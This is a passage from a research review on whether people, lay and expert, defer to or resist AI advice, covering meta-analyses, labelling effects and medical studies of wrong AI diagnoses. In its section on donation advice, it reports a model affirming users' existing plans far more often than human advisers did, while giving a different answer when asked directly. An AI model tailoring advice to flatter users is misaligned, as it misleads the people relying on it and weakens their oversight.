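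*Human favoritism, not AI aversion* could explain some of these results. In its experiments on persuasive writing, people thought more highly of content when they knew that human experts had made it, but knowing that AI was involved did not lower their opinion. In the legal study by Schneiders and colleagues, labels also raised the lawyers' ratings without lowering ChatGPT-4o's. If labels raise people's opinion of experts without lowering their opinion of AI, telling users that an answer comes from AI will do little to make them careful when there is no expert answer beside it. The results on doctors who use AI are harder to explain this way, unless any hint of AI reduces the advantage a doctor gets from being a human expert.

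### Judging advice and acting on it

*The Human Superiority Effect in Advice Taking*, a meta-analysis by Jin, Yang, Freling and Janakiraman, tried to reconcile the conflicting findings by separating studies in which people evaluate advice as bystanders from studies in which they decide whether to accept it. Bystanders showed no significant preference for either source, whereas decision-makers generally preferred human advice. This preference was weaker when the decision felt remote, for example because it had little personal relevance. According to the American Marketing Association's summary, *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI*, people are more likely to adopt a health plan that a human recommends, but rate an AI's plan just as highly when they don't have to act on it.

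This would explain why AI looked so strong in the studies in the previous section, which mostly collected ratings. It would also mean that users, who have to live with the decision, lean towards human experts, while raters, who only evaluate, show no such preference.

The distinction doesn't fit the two health projects very well, though. Landrum and colleagues' participants were bystanders to a fictional patient's problem and still preferred the nurse. Their preference was also weaker, relative to other influences, when they said whether the patient should take the advice than when they judged its credibility. Jin and colleagues' account predicts the reverse.

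### Vignettes and real chatbots

Most of this evidence comes from vignettes, in which people read about a made-up situation and say what they think or would do. Unlike these participants, someone who types a question into a chatbot has already decided that it is worth asking. She also has a problem of her own, can ask follow-up questions, and may have no doctor available at that moment.

The vignette studies included many people who would never be in her position. In Landrum and colleagues' experiment, 52% had never used generative AI or had tried it only once or twice. Reis and colleagues found that participants with better opinions of AI rated the chatbot's advice more highly, so people who choose to use a chatbot probably discount its advice less than the average participant did. Landrum and colleagues, and Reis and colleagues in their second study, also removed anyone who couldn't correctly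 identify the source. The effect would presumably be smaller among readers who pay less attention to labels.

When researchers have measured something closer to behaviour, the penalty for AI has often disappeared. At the end of their second study, Reis and colleagues let participants save a link to the platform that had supposedly produced the answers. Similar shares of the AI group (18.5%) and the doctor group (19.3%) saved it, although the AI group had said they were less willing to follow the advice. Reis and colleagues acknowledge that saving a link shows interest in a tool but does not mean people would follow its advice.

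Labels made no difference to investment behaviour in *The Psychological Inference That Drives AI Credibility* either. Hedrih (2026), in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages*, describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 Americans read arguments about public policy. The arguments shifted their views by almost 10 percentage points on average. Whether the label named AI or a human expert made no difference, although most participants believed the label.

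The penalty may also be fading. *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), a meta-analysis of 440 effects from 76,142 people over two decades, found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The aversion was close to zero in the most recent years and smaller in more realistic studies. The average covers robots as well as software, and fields from transport to business, so it doesn't show how people compare a chatbot with a doctor. But both trends suggest that vignettes, especially older ones, overstate how wary today's chatbot users are. Consistent with this, three quarters of Luettgau and colleagues' participants said they had followed GPT-4o's personal advice.

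Vignettes may better predict an earlier decision, whether to consult an AI at all. The Erb Institute's *Will people take advice from AI to make important decisions?* describes research in which people strongly preferred human experts to AI, more so for health than for finance. Someone who has that preference and can see a doctor may never open the chatbot, and so wouldn't be overseeing it.

### A discount on right and wrong answers alike

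If this view is right, lay reviewers would catch more errors than the previous section suggests, but they would also reject more correct answers. An "AI" label appears on both correct and incorrect answers, so it can make readers more suspicious (a shift in criterion, in signal detection terms) without improving their ability to tell the two apart (their sensitivity).

A rough calculation shows that suspicion of AI labels helps overseers only a little. In Shekar and colleagues' study, lay readers, who didn't know the source, rejected 13% of GPT-3's inaccurate answers and 5% of its accurate ones. Suppose an AI label made them more suspicious by 0.3 standard deviations, about the size of the penalty that Reis and colleagues found. They would then reject about 20% of the inaccurate answers and 9% of the accurate ones. If 20 of every 100 answers were inaccurate, they would reject one or two more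 inaccurate answers and about three more accurate ones. The share of inaccurate answers among those they accepted would fall only from 18.6% to 17.9%. With a better model that was wrong 5 times in 100, they would reject about ten more accurate answers for each additional inaccurate one.

Lay review could be an even worse check if reviewers reject what sounds wrong to them, as Landrum and colleagues' participants tended to. They would then resist accurate advice that contradicts common belief and accept errors that agree with it. However, Landrum and colleagues did not include any clearly wrong advice. Landrum told Dolan (2026), in *People trust human nurses more than AI*, that the study measured how people evaluate advice, not whether they can tell when it is wrong.

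People may be especially reluctant to believe good news from an AI. In five studies summarised in the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad*, people were less willing to follow an AI's recommendation than a human's when the diagnosis was reassuring, and the effect was stronger in people with more anxiety about their health. This distrust may lead to an unnecessary appointment if the AI is right that a symptom is harmless, but it could save a life if the AI is wrong.

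The harm from rejecting a good answer depends on what the user does next. A user who distrusts the chatbot and sees a doctor loses some time and money. If she can't get an appointment, she has to rely on her own judgement, which on a medical question may well be worse than the answer she rejected.

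## The case that the task and the comparison decide

The evidence for the previous two views comes from very different experiments. Logg and colleagues had people guess a stranger's weight with help from an algorithm or a fellow participant, while Landrum and colleagues had people judge advice about chest pain from a nurse or a chatbot. On a third view, both sets of findings are real, and people's preference depends on the task and on which human the AI is compared with. If so, lay overseers will defer to AI on some tasks and resist it on others.

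### Capability and personal treatment

Qin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, propose the Capability–Personalization Framework to sort the results. People prefer AI to a human when they think that the AI is more capable at the task and that the task doesn't require treating anyone as an individual. If either condition fails, they prefer the human. MIT Sloan's *Why people favor AI in certain domains but not others* gives examples. People tend to favour AI for forecasting a product's sales or working out which period a painting comes from. They resist it for diagnosing skin cancer or recommending films, even where it does as well as people, because those tasks feel personal. Running an experiment with human participants is less personal, but AI has not yet shown competence at it.

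To test the rule, Qin and colleagues pooled 442 comparisons between AI and humans from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. Coders rated each kind of decision for how capable AI seemed and how necessary personal treatment seemed. People preferred AI by 0.27 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37) when AI seemed capable and personal treatment seemed unnecessary. In the other cases, they preferred humans by 0.50 (0.37 to 0.63). Qin and colleagues call these preferences appreciation and aversion whether or not the AI and the human were equally accurate, so neither figure shows that people were mistaken.

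An effect size of 0.5 means that the average response to the human was half a standard deviation higher than the average response to the AI. If ratings on a seven-point scale have a standard deviation of about 1.4 points, the gap is 0.7 points. If we picked at random one person who rated the human and one who rated the AI, the human would get the higher rating about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if people had no preference. With an effect of 0.27 in the AI's favour, the AI would get the higher rating about 58% of the time. Both preferences are modest, and many people in every group go against them.

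The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* splits the results into four groups. The table excludes eight outliers. Positive numbers favour AI, and the last column gives the range in which about 80% of new results should fall.

| AI seen as more capable? | Personal treatment seen as necessary? | Average effect | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 0.27 | −0.14 to 0.67 |
| Yes | Yes | −0.43 | −0.67 to −0.19 |
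| No | Yes | −0.36 | −0.87 to 0.15 |
| No | No | −0.47 | −1.12 to 0.17 |

The averages fit the rule well, but three of the four ranges include zero. Even where both conditions hold, roughly one new result in five would favour humans. The most dependable row covers cases where people think AI is more capable but want personal treatment, although it includes only 14 samples.

People also leaned more towards AI when researchers measured attitudes rather than behaviour, and when each participant saw only one source (a between-subjects design) rather than both (a within-subjects design). Someone who has a doctor's letter as well as a chatbot's advice is in the position of the participants who saw both, while someone with only the chatbot is not. Similarly, Önkal and colleagues found that a statistical method's stock forecasts lost influence once an expert's advice appeared beside them.

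Qin and colleagues also found that people favoured AI more strongly when it was a physical robot than when it was software, and in countries with low unemployment. People favoured humans more strongly in countries with high levels of education and internet use. The pooled studies date from 2000 to 2022, before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

### A small and shrinking reluctance

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, pooled 287 effects from 136 studies with over 119,000 participants. On average, people responded less favourably to AI than to a human by 0.15 standard deviations (0.08 to 0.22), less than a third of the aversion that Qin and colleagues found where their conditions were not met. The effects ranged widely, from −2.04 to 1.53, and more than a quarter favoured AI.

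After adjusting for other differences between studies, Li and colleagues found that the aversion shrank by about 0.02 standard deviations per year. At that pace, an average aversion of 0.15 would disappear in seven or eight years, which is consistent with the near-zero aversion that *Not all AI is created equal* found in the most recent studies.

Li and colleagues agree with Qin and colleagues that perceived capability matters. Acceptance was 0.48 standard deviations higher when people thought the AI was better than humans at the task, though only 21 of the 287 effects came from such cases. Acceptance was 0.20 lower for moral decisions and 0.23 lower for tasks involving sensitive personal information. It was 0.34 lower when the AI carried out a decision itself than when it only gave advice. An approver might therefore be warier of a model that sends letters than of one that suggests wording,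 even if both make the same mistakes.

The two meta-analyses agree only in part on study design. Li and colleagues found no difference between studies that showed participants one source and studies that showed both. After adjusting for other factors, they found that acceptance was 0.27 standard deviations lower in behaviour than in attitudes, but the unadjusted averages were similar (−0.17 and −0.12).

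### Asking people to choose

For *In Praise of Computation*, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) described diverse situations to people and asked whether they would want a human or an algorithm in each. People split about evenly. Many moved towards the algorithm after learning something about it, but many others did not.

*Do People Like Algorithms?* (2023), an earlier working paper by the same researchers, found that briefly describing the data behind the algorithm shifted preferences strongly towards it, while briefly describing the human's experience shifted them moderately towards the human. Giving both descriptions still favoured the algorithm. At least a third of people kept their preference regardless. Neither description is a track record, so people may have inferred accuracy from the mention of data. A chatbot's developer could easily describe the data behind a model that makes frequent errors.

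A larger study did not find the same even split. *On Preferring People to Algorithms* (Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch, 2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in six countries about ten decisions, most of which involved serious risks. A strong majority in every country preferred a human. That majority grew by 3 percentage points when respondents read about the human's expertise, shrank by 11 when they read about the algorithm's data, and shrank by 8 when they read about both. Among respondents who had read about the algorithm's data, those with good past experiences of algorithms were more likely to prefer the algorithm.

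The stakes may explain some of the difference between the two results. The University of Arizona's *Algorithms are Making Many of Your Decisions* reports that 52.2% of about 4,000 people surveyed chose an algorithm over a human to decide matters ranging from a coffee-shop gift card to a place in a clinical trial. Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*, which describes the same research, adds that people wanted a person involved as the stakes rose and tended to stay with whichever decision-maker they were given first. A nearly even split can therefore combine small decisions that people would leave to an algorithm with large ones that they wouldn't.

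### Who the human is

Capability is relative, so the human adviser's skill should matter as much as the AI's. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) conclude that it does, drawing partly on Hou and Jung's work. They also cite Hou and Jung's finding that the type of task makes a visible difference when the human and the algorithm seem about equally expert. A large gap in expertise may outweigh the effect of the task.

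Neither meta-analysis tested whether it matters if the human is an expert or a layperson, which is a weakness in both. Qin and colleagues tested about a dozen other features of the AI, the study, the sample and the country, and Li and colleagues tested 22. Some of the apparent effect of the task may come from who the AI is compared with. Medical studies usually compare AI with a doctor, and guessing games usually compare it with another player, so a preference for humans in medicine could reflect respect for doctors as well as a wish for personal treatment.

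### Letting advice in and acting on it

Vodrahalli and colleagues use an activation-integration model to describe what the source of advice changes. In this model, a person first decides whether to use the advice at all (activation) and then how far to move her answer (integration). They counted someone as activated if she moved her answer by at least 3.5% of the scale after seeing the advice. The advice was identical under the AI and human labels, and participants read that it was 80% accurate. The human label referred to other people, not experts.

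| Task | Source participants expected to do better | Activated, human label | Activated, AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dating paintings | AI | 46.0% | 52.3% |
| Recognising cities | AI | 48.2% | 54.5% |
| Guessing income | AI | 41.8% | 47.5% |
| Spotting sarcasm | Humans | 39.8% | 34.0% |

People responded more to advice labeled as coming from the source they expected to do better, and their preference reversed for sarcasm. The label and their beliefs about who was better at the task predicted whether they used the advice, but not how far they then moved toward it. People who were unsure of their first answer were more likely to use the advice and also moved further. This is a concern for oversight because lay people often have good reason to be unsure, and a label does little to limit how far they move once they have decided to use the advice.

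The activation result is less stable than it appears in the table. When Vodrahalli and colleagues repeated the painting task but described the advice as 65% or 95% accurate, the link between beliefs and activation disappeared at 65% and reversed at 95%. In a small test, 37 dermatologists decided whether to biopsy skin lesions, and their activation rates were almost identical for advice labeled as coming from AI (29.7%) and from a human (29.8%).

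People's behaviour does not always match their trust in an adviser, even when they talk to a real one. Maier and colleagues entered participants in a lottery for £97 and asked how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. They were told which kind of adviser they had, but only 64% of those with a human adviser believed it. The study had 572 participants, about 150 of whom acted as advisers.

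People rated the model's trustworthiness at 5.64 out of 7 and the human advisers' at 4.35, a difference of 0.92 standard deviations. They also found the model's advice more convincing. The ratings still favoured the model when Maier and colleagues looked only at people who believed their human adviser was human. But average donations were £25.80 after talking to the model, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

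Trust may still affect behaviour, but greater trust in one adviser would probably have changed little here because the model and the human advisers suggested similar amounts. When they suggested an amount, the model's average was £36.70 and the humans' was £35.90. The model seems to have adapted its advice to the person it was talking to. It affirmed what the person was planning in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers, but when asked for its own decision outside a conversation, it gave the full £97 to charity all 20 times. A better test would have the two advisers recommend different things, and a test of oversight would also need a right answer, which a donation doesn't have.

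In Reis and colleagues' study, participants instead gave higher ratings under the doctor's label, but they were about equally interested in saving a link to the platform whichever label they saw. In both cases, the clear gap in ratings did not appear in people's behaviour. The two meta-analyses suggest that behaviour favours humans somewhat more than attitudes do, but they average over very different actions. Trust ratings are therefore weak evidence of whether someone will accept a model's errors or catch them.

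### Facts, diagnoses and moral judgements

Lay people seem likely to defer to AI most on factual claims. Checking a date or a statute requires no personal treatment, and many people expect a computer to be good at it. Sunstein and Gaffe describe research by Castelo and colleagues in which people preferred algorithms for driving directions, data analysis and weather forecasts, but humans for recommending romantic partners and writing songs. *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence* reports that people increasingly relied on algorithms over other people as a task became harder. Lay people are also least able to check the answers to hard questions themselves.

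For a diagnosis, the prediction depends on the overseer's role. MIT Sloan's article notes that a recruiter may see CV screening as impersonal while an applicant sees it as very personal. By the same reasoning, a patient reading about her own symptoms should lean towards a doctor's diagnosis, while a clerk approving a hundred such diagnoses, or a rater scoring them for training, should be more willing to accept the model's. If so, the overseers whose judgements affect the most patients would also be the most willing to defer to the model.

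Moral judgements seem to meet neither condition, since people tend to doubt that machines can make them and often want their own circumstances considered. Yet in Meincke and colleagues' study, the strong preference for a human expert largely disappeared among people who had read both answers. And in an experiment reported in Live Science's *Would you prefer AI to make major life decisions for you?*, 64% of participants preferred an algorithm to a person for deciding how much they would earn for a set of tasks, even though this is a question of fairness. They were still generally happier with the decisions people made.

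Even where these predictions are right, they are about how readily people accept AI answers, not how well they tell right answers from wrong ones. A belief that AI is good at law, like an "AI" label, applies equally to a correct citation and an invented one, so it should mainly change the overseer's criterion for accepting an answer. The danger is greatest on tasks where people overestimate the model's ability.

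### Prediction or sorting

Qin and colleagues collected studies whose results were already known, then showed that two ratings could separate them. But not every pair of ratings would have worked. They also had 13 coders rate how analytical and how emotional each decision was, and no combination that included either rating identified a group of decisions where people reliably preferred AI.

Perceived capability is a less impressive predictor than it first appears, though. Someone who thinks AI is better than a human at a task will tend to prefer it, so this half of the rule comes close to restating the preference it is meant to explain. The need for personal treatment adds more, because it accounts for people turning down an AI that they believe is better, but it is easy to apply after the fact. *Putting a human in the loop* reports an experiment in which people knew that a human and an algorithm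 were equally accurate and chose the algorithm's recommendations 66% of the time. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, people comparing decision-makers with equivalent performance chose the human more often, by 7.6 percentage points in a crime scenario and 4.3 in a loan scenario. One could explain the difference by saying that crime and loans call for individual treatment, but one could have found a reason for the opposite result too.

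A proper test would measure people's beliefs about a new set of tasks, publish the predictions, and only then collect the choices. Vodrahalli and colleagues came closest, since they asked the participants themselves which source would do better, although mostly after the tasks. Qin and colleagues pooled both that study and Logg and colleagues', so neither provides independent confirmation. The change of mind in Meincke and colleagues' study also suggests that the rule may be better at predicting whom people expect to believe than whom they believe after reading a fluent answer, which is when oversight begins.

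Few studies yet compare a current model with a real expert, both correctly labelled, on questions that have a known answer and that lay people must act on. Such a study would have to include cases where the model is wrong and the expert is right. The legal study by Schneiders and colleagues lacked graded answers, and the medical study by Shekar and colleagues lacked accurate source labels. Neither measures how often lay people catch the model's errors when they can see a professional contradict it and must decide which to follow.

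## Whether expertise protects against wrong AI advice

Someone who knows a subject can check an AI's answer against more knowledge than a lay person can. The three views first disagree on whether that makes her a better overseer. If lay people defer to AI because they can't tell good answers from bad ones, people who know more should catch more errors. If the word "AI" mainly makes people suspicious, experts may be more suspicious than others and reject good advice along with bad. If people compare the AI's ability with the alternative, an expert will compare it with her own, so she will do well only if she is right about which of them is better.

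### Professional forecasters who discounted advice

Expertise can make people too reluctant to take advice. In Experiment 4, Logg and colleagues compared 301 lay people recruited online with 70 US national security professionals, mostly government employees or contractors, who made forecasts more often in their jobs. Everyone guessed a person's weight from a photograph and gave probabilities for three events:

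- Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 battery-powered cars in 2016.
- A North American country, the EU or an EU member state would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of 2016.
- The United Kingdom would invoke Article 50, the formal start of Brexit, before July 2017.

They then saw advice and could revise their answers. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm. Others read that it came from another person (for the weight) or was the average forecast of entrants in a forecasting tournament (for the events).

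Lay people gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. The professionals gave it little weight under either label, less than the 30% typical in such experiments. The gap between the two groups was 0.60 standard deviations. Both groups forecast about equally well when the advice was labelled as human, but lay people forecast better than the professionals when it was labelled as an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues conclude that discounting good advice made the professionals less accurate.

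The finding about accuracy is weaker than the finding about weight because it depends on only three events. Logg and colleagues measured error with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2. The advice put Tesla's chance at 20%, and Tesla fell short by about 3,800 cars, for a score of 0.08. It put the chance for Article 50 at 54%, for a score of 0.42. But it put the chance of the sanctions at only 12%, and they came two days before the deadline, for a score of 1.55. The average is 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 from answering 50% every time, so it is hard to tell how much accuracy the professionals lost by ignoring this advice. Logg and colleagues also acknowledge that the two groups differed in more than expertise.

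### Lay people judging moles

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave lay people, medical students and physicians some wrong AI advice, so the study can test whether expertise protects against it. *Nature Medicine* published the study in August 2026 under a different title.

The 623 lay participants each classified 12 photographs as showing either a melanoma or an ordinary mole. They had first read a short lesson on warning signs, such as asymmetry and irregular borders, and practised on two examples. Their only advice came from a specialised image classifier, which they knew was an AI. The researchers selected the photographs so that the AI classified ten correctly and two incorrectly for every participant, an accuracy of 83.3%.

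Each participant saw the AI's diagnosis in one of four forms. The simplest showed only the diagnosis and the model's confidence. A second added a heat map of the areas that had influenced the model, and a third added similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth added a short written explanation by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images and is several generations old. A separate classifier made the diagnoses, and the researchers prompted GPT-4V to explain the reasons for them to a lay person, so whenever the classifier was wrong, GPT-4V's explanation supported the wrong answer.

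The AI's help raised average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. Nearly all of the improvement was on ordinary moles, where accuracy rose by 11 points. On melanomas it rose by half a point, which could easily be chance. The AI mainly helped people avoid mistaking harmless moles for cancer. Its effect also depended heavily on whether its advice was right or wrong, as shown here by the change in accuracy in percentage points.

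| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

In every row, a wrong diagnosis did more harm than a right one did good. The AI's advice helped overall only because it was right five times as often as it was wrong. Written explanations increased both the benefit and the harm, which would be expected if they made people more willing to accept any diagnosis. The evidence for this is modest, because explanations significantly widened the gap between the effects of right and wrong advice compared with the bare diagnosis, but neither the larger gain nor the larger loss was significant by itself.

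In one case, the classifier mistook an unusual but benign mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's explanation included the sentence "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Participants had just learned that lopsidedness is a warning sign, and this mole did look irregular. A dermatologist would know that some benign moles look like this, but the lesson had not taught lay participants how to tell them from melanomas.

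### Physicians and medical students

The 153 primary care physicians had a harder task. They looked at 12 images of skin conditions and typed up to three diagnoses for each, with auto-completion from a list of 445 diseases. The AI was right about 79% of the time. Without it, the physicians' first diagnosis was right in 11.5% of cases, and at least one of their diagnoses was right in 16.1%. With it, these figures rose by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

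When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever form of explanation they saw. Written explanations had helped lay people most but helped physicians least, raising the accuracy of the first diagnosis by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for a diagnosis alone. This difference was not significant.

Xu told Zewe in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against their training, while a non-expert may use the same explanation to form an initial opinion. This is plausible, but the physicians' results can't establish it. Their first diagnosis was right only about one time in nine, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much. A physician who replaced her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong diagnosis would also get the same score as one who kept her own. The lay participants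 started at 70%, so their accuracy could drop much more. Xu and colleagues warn that the two studies are not directly comparable because their tasks differed.

Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' cases to 320 medical students, to compare people on the same task. The students relied on the AI more than the physicians did, whether it was right or wrong. They called participants "deferential" if they were never right when the AI was wrong. After adjusting for other differences, Xu and colleagues found that the share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points lower among physicians than among students (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). It was also 7.3 points lower among participants with more knowledge of skin disease (2.2 to 12.4).

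These differences are fairly small, and each participant saw only two or three wrong diagnoses. The measure also doesn't distinguish deference from lack of skill, because someone who could not have diagnosed those cases unaided would count as deferential even if she had ignored the AI.

The same problem affects another of the study's findings. Deferential lay participants had been less accurate than the rest before seeing the AI's advice (65.8% compared with 72.5%). Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may well be true, but less skilled people would have missed more of those cases even without the AI's advice.

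### Wrong advice about X-rays and lung scans

Physicians did less well in two earlier studies. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) asked 138 radiologists and 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often read chest X-rays but have less training in it, to diagnose eight chest X-rays. Each X-ray came with advice, which was accurate in six cases and inaccurate in two. Human experts had prepared all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI system and the others that it came from an experienced radiologist.

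In Gaube and colleagues' study, radiologists performed 40% better with accurate advice than with inaccurate advice, and the other physicians 38% better. Radiologists rated the advice as lower in quality when they thought it came from AI, but whether it was labelled as AI advice made no significant difference to either group's accuracy. The study had no group that worked without advice, so it could not measure how far wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy below its usual level.

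Radiologists resisted the errors better than the other physicians. When the advice was inaccurate, 28% of radiologists got both diagnoses wrong, compared with 42% of the other physicians, and 28% got both right, compared with 17%. Even so, about as many radiologists missed both errors as caught both. Bad advice was especially harmful on X-rays whose abnormality lay where physicians often fail to look, such as behind the heart.

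Jussupow, Spohrer and colleagues (2021), in *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions?*, did measure how physicians performed alone. The 47 participants in their main experiment were novices, either medical students or physicians with up to a year of clinical experience. They looked at lung scans and decided whether each patient had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). They diagnosed the first patient alone. For each of the next two, they also saw a recommendation from what they believed was an AI system with 90% accuracy. The researchers had made up both recommendations, one right and one wrong.

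The novices were right 77% of the time on their own, 90% with correct advice and 55% with wrong advice. Of the 44 who noticed the wrong advice, 36 had first made the correct diagnosis but only 24 ended with it, so at least 12 gave up a correct answer.

Participants thought aloud, so Jussupow and colleagues could follow how this happened. One woman correctly suspected COPD, then saw that the AI disagreed. She reasoned that she was not an expert on the disease and switched to the AI's answer without looking at the scan again. A man who had noticed several signs of COPD settled on emphysema instead, which let him agree with the AI that the patient did not have COPD while still recording that something was wrong.

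Jussupow and colleagues also tested 12 radiologists with an average of nine years' experience. When wrong advice contradicted them, the radiologists went back over the evidence more than the novices did. But they also more often ignored correct advice or reached a compromise like the emphysema diagnosis. They were not significantly more accurate than the novices, whether the advice was right or wrong, but with only 12 radiologists the study could have missed a small or moderate difference.

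### Knowledge, years of practice and feeling like an expert

These results are easier to reconcile if we separate what people know from how long they have practised and how expert they feel. Knowledge should help an overseer tell wrong advice from right, while feeling like an expert may only make her reject more of both.

The best evidence of protection is for knowledge of the particular task. Radiologists resisted wrong advice about X-rays better than physicians from other specialties. In the dermatology study, participants who knew more about skin disease were less likely to defer, even after Xu and colleagues adjusted for years of experience and whether participants were students or physicians. However, participants probably rated their own knowledge rather than being tested on it. People who did better on a short reasoning test were also less likely to defer, so part of the protection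 may come from a habit of checking one's first thought.

Years of practice are a poorer guide to who resists wrong AI advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, says resistance to the AI's errors increased directly with clinical experience. In the detailed results, however, the share of participants who were deferential was 16 points lower among those with 10 to 20 years' experience than among those with one to three, but not significantly lower among those with five to ten years or more than 20. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists with more experience made more accurate diagnoses overall, but nothing the researchers measured about either group predicted who would follow wrong advice. Among the novices who read lung scans, clinical experience made no detectable difference to who caught the error.

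Self-rated expertise did not protect those novices either, since participants who rejected the wrong advice had rated their own expertise almost exactly the same as those who accepted it. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) sums up earlier research as showing that experts tend to under-rely on advice and novices to over-rely on it. In an exploratory analysis of an investment task, *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) likewise reports that people with more investment expertise moved less towards an AI's advice, even though they rated the AI higher on moral trust. However, taking less advice does not necessarily mean catching more errors, and the national security professionals may have lost accuracy by doing so.

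Lay overseers are particularly at risk of feeling like experts after reading an AI's answer when they are not. Columbia DBMI describes patients who read a polished explanation and come away with "an unearned sense of expertise", which a doctor then has to undo. In Xu and colleagues' study, lay participants became slightly more confident with the AI's help. When the AI was wrong, those who had read written explanations were worse at matching their confidence to their accuracy.

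### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

If experts resist errors because they have their own view to compare with the AI's, one remedy is to make everyone form a view before seeing the AI's. Xu and colleagues recommend this for clinicians, and their experiments tested it with lay people and physicians. Some participants gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. Others saw the AI's diagnosis from the start, answered, and then reconsidered after it disappeared from the screen.

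Seeing the AI's answer first seemed to make people more deferential. The share of lay participants who were deferential was 8.4 percentage points higher on average, but the difference was not significant after adjustments. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, in the group that read written explanations. The physicians' apparent resistance may therefore depend partly on having thought about the case before seeing the AI's answer.

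But the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group. In the preprint's abstract, Xu and colleagues wrote that showing the AI's suggestion first led to worse outcomes when the suggestion was wrong. In the published abstract, listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, they wrote only that showing it first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

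Jussupow and colleagues also tested the remedy on 21 more novices, who assessed each scan before seeing the AI's recommendation. These novices were not significantly better at rejecting wrong advice than those who saw the scan and recommendation together, but they more often dismissed the AI without considering its answer. Committing to an answer seems to make people keep it, which helps only if the answer is right.

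A first answer is most useful when a disagreement prompts someone to look again. One of the novices deliberately read the scan without looking at the AI's recommendation and concluded that the patient had COPD. When she saw that the AI's answer was different, she rechecked the whole image, considered what might support that answer, and correctly kept her own, though she had enough training to know what a healthy lung looks like.

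A lay overseer often doesn't have that kind of knowledge. Suppose someone answers yes-or-no questions with 80% accuracy, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. She will disagree with 80% of the AI's wrong answers and only 20% of its right ones, so a disagreement is a good reason to check. Someone who guesses will disagree with half of each, so her disagreement is no evidence that the AI is wrong. On an open-ended question, she may have no initial answer, or one that differs from the AI's whether the AI is right or wrong.

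The lay participants in the dermatology study had two advantages over most chatbot users, since they had just had a lesson and only had to choose between two options. The HealthTap reader who wanted to know about lung surgery had neither. Asking her to guess first could even do harm, because people often become attached to their guesses.

Having people answer before they see the AI's answer also can't expose a mistake that they and the AI share. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues pooled, most of the wrong AI answers that people accepted were ones they would have given anyway. Answering first takes time too, and a clerk who had to draft each letter before reading the model's version would lose most of the benefit of the model.

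Lay people could instead write down what they observe. Someone who can't diagnose a mole can still note whether its two halves match before reading in the AI's explanation that they don't. In Columbia DBMI's article, Xu similarly argues that health AI should help patients bring their doctors observations and questions instead of a verdict. None of these studies tested whether noting observations first helps lay people catch errors. It would probably help least with questions like the traffic ticket question, where the reader needed to know which law applied.

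## Whether people learn from the errors they see

A lay overseer who can't check an answer may still learn from experience how far to trust its source. If a chatbot's last three answers about parking rules turned out to be wrong, she can be wary of the next one without knowing the law. Older experiments suggest that people overreact to errors and abandon a good algorithm after watching it make mistakes, while newer experiments with chatbots suggest that people often don't learn from errors at all. The main difference between the experiments is whether anyone told the participants the right answers.

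### Watching a model miss

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies in which people decided whether to bet on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. The largest, Study 3b, had 1,036 participants recruited online. The task, which Logg and colleagues also used, was to forecast a US state's rank, from 1 to 50, by number of airline passengers. Before betting, one group saw ten of the model's forecasts alongside the correct ranks. Another group made ten forecasts of their own and saw how they had done, a third saw both sets of results, and a fourth saw neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's next forecast or their own would determine a bonus of up to $1.

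The model's forecasts were off by about four ranks on average and the participants' by about eight, so betting on the model was the better choice in every group. But people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to bet on it, even if they thought it more likely than themselves to get a rank exactly right. Among people who thought this, 55% of those who had seen its forecasts bet on it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

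Watching the model made people's beliefs about it more accurate. It ranked 6 of the 50 states exactly right. Participants who had seen no forecasts expected it to get 30 right, while those who had watched it expected 15 or 16. But to bet well, participants had to judge whether the model was better than they were, and seeing that their own errors were larger than the model's hardly changed their confidence in themselves.

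Across the five studies, 83% of the people who saw both sets of forecasts saw the model do better, yet this group was among the least likely to choose it. In Study 4, the alternative to the model was an anonymous earlier participant, and people were still less likely to choose the model after seeing its forecasts, so attachment to their own judgement can't be the whole explanation. None of the studies offered an expert as the alternative, and participants always knew which forecasts came from the model.

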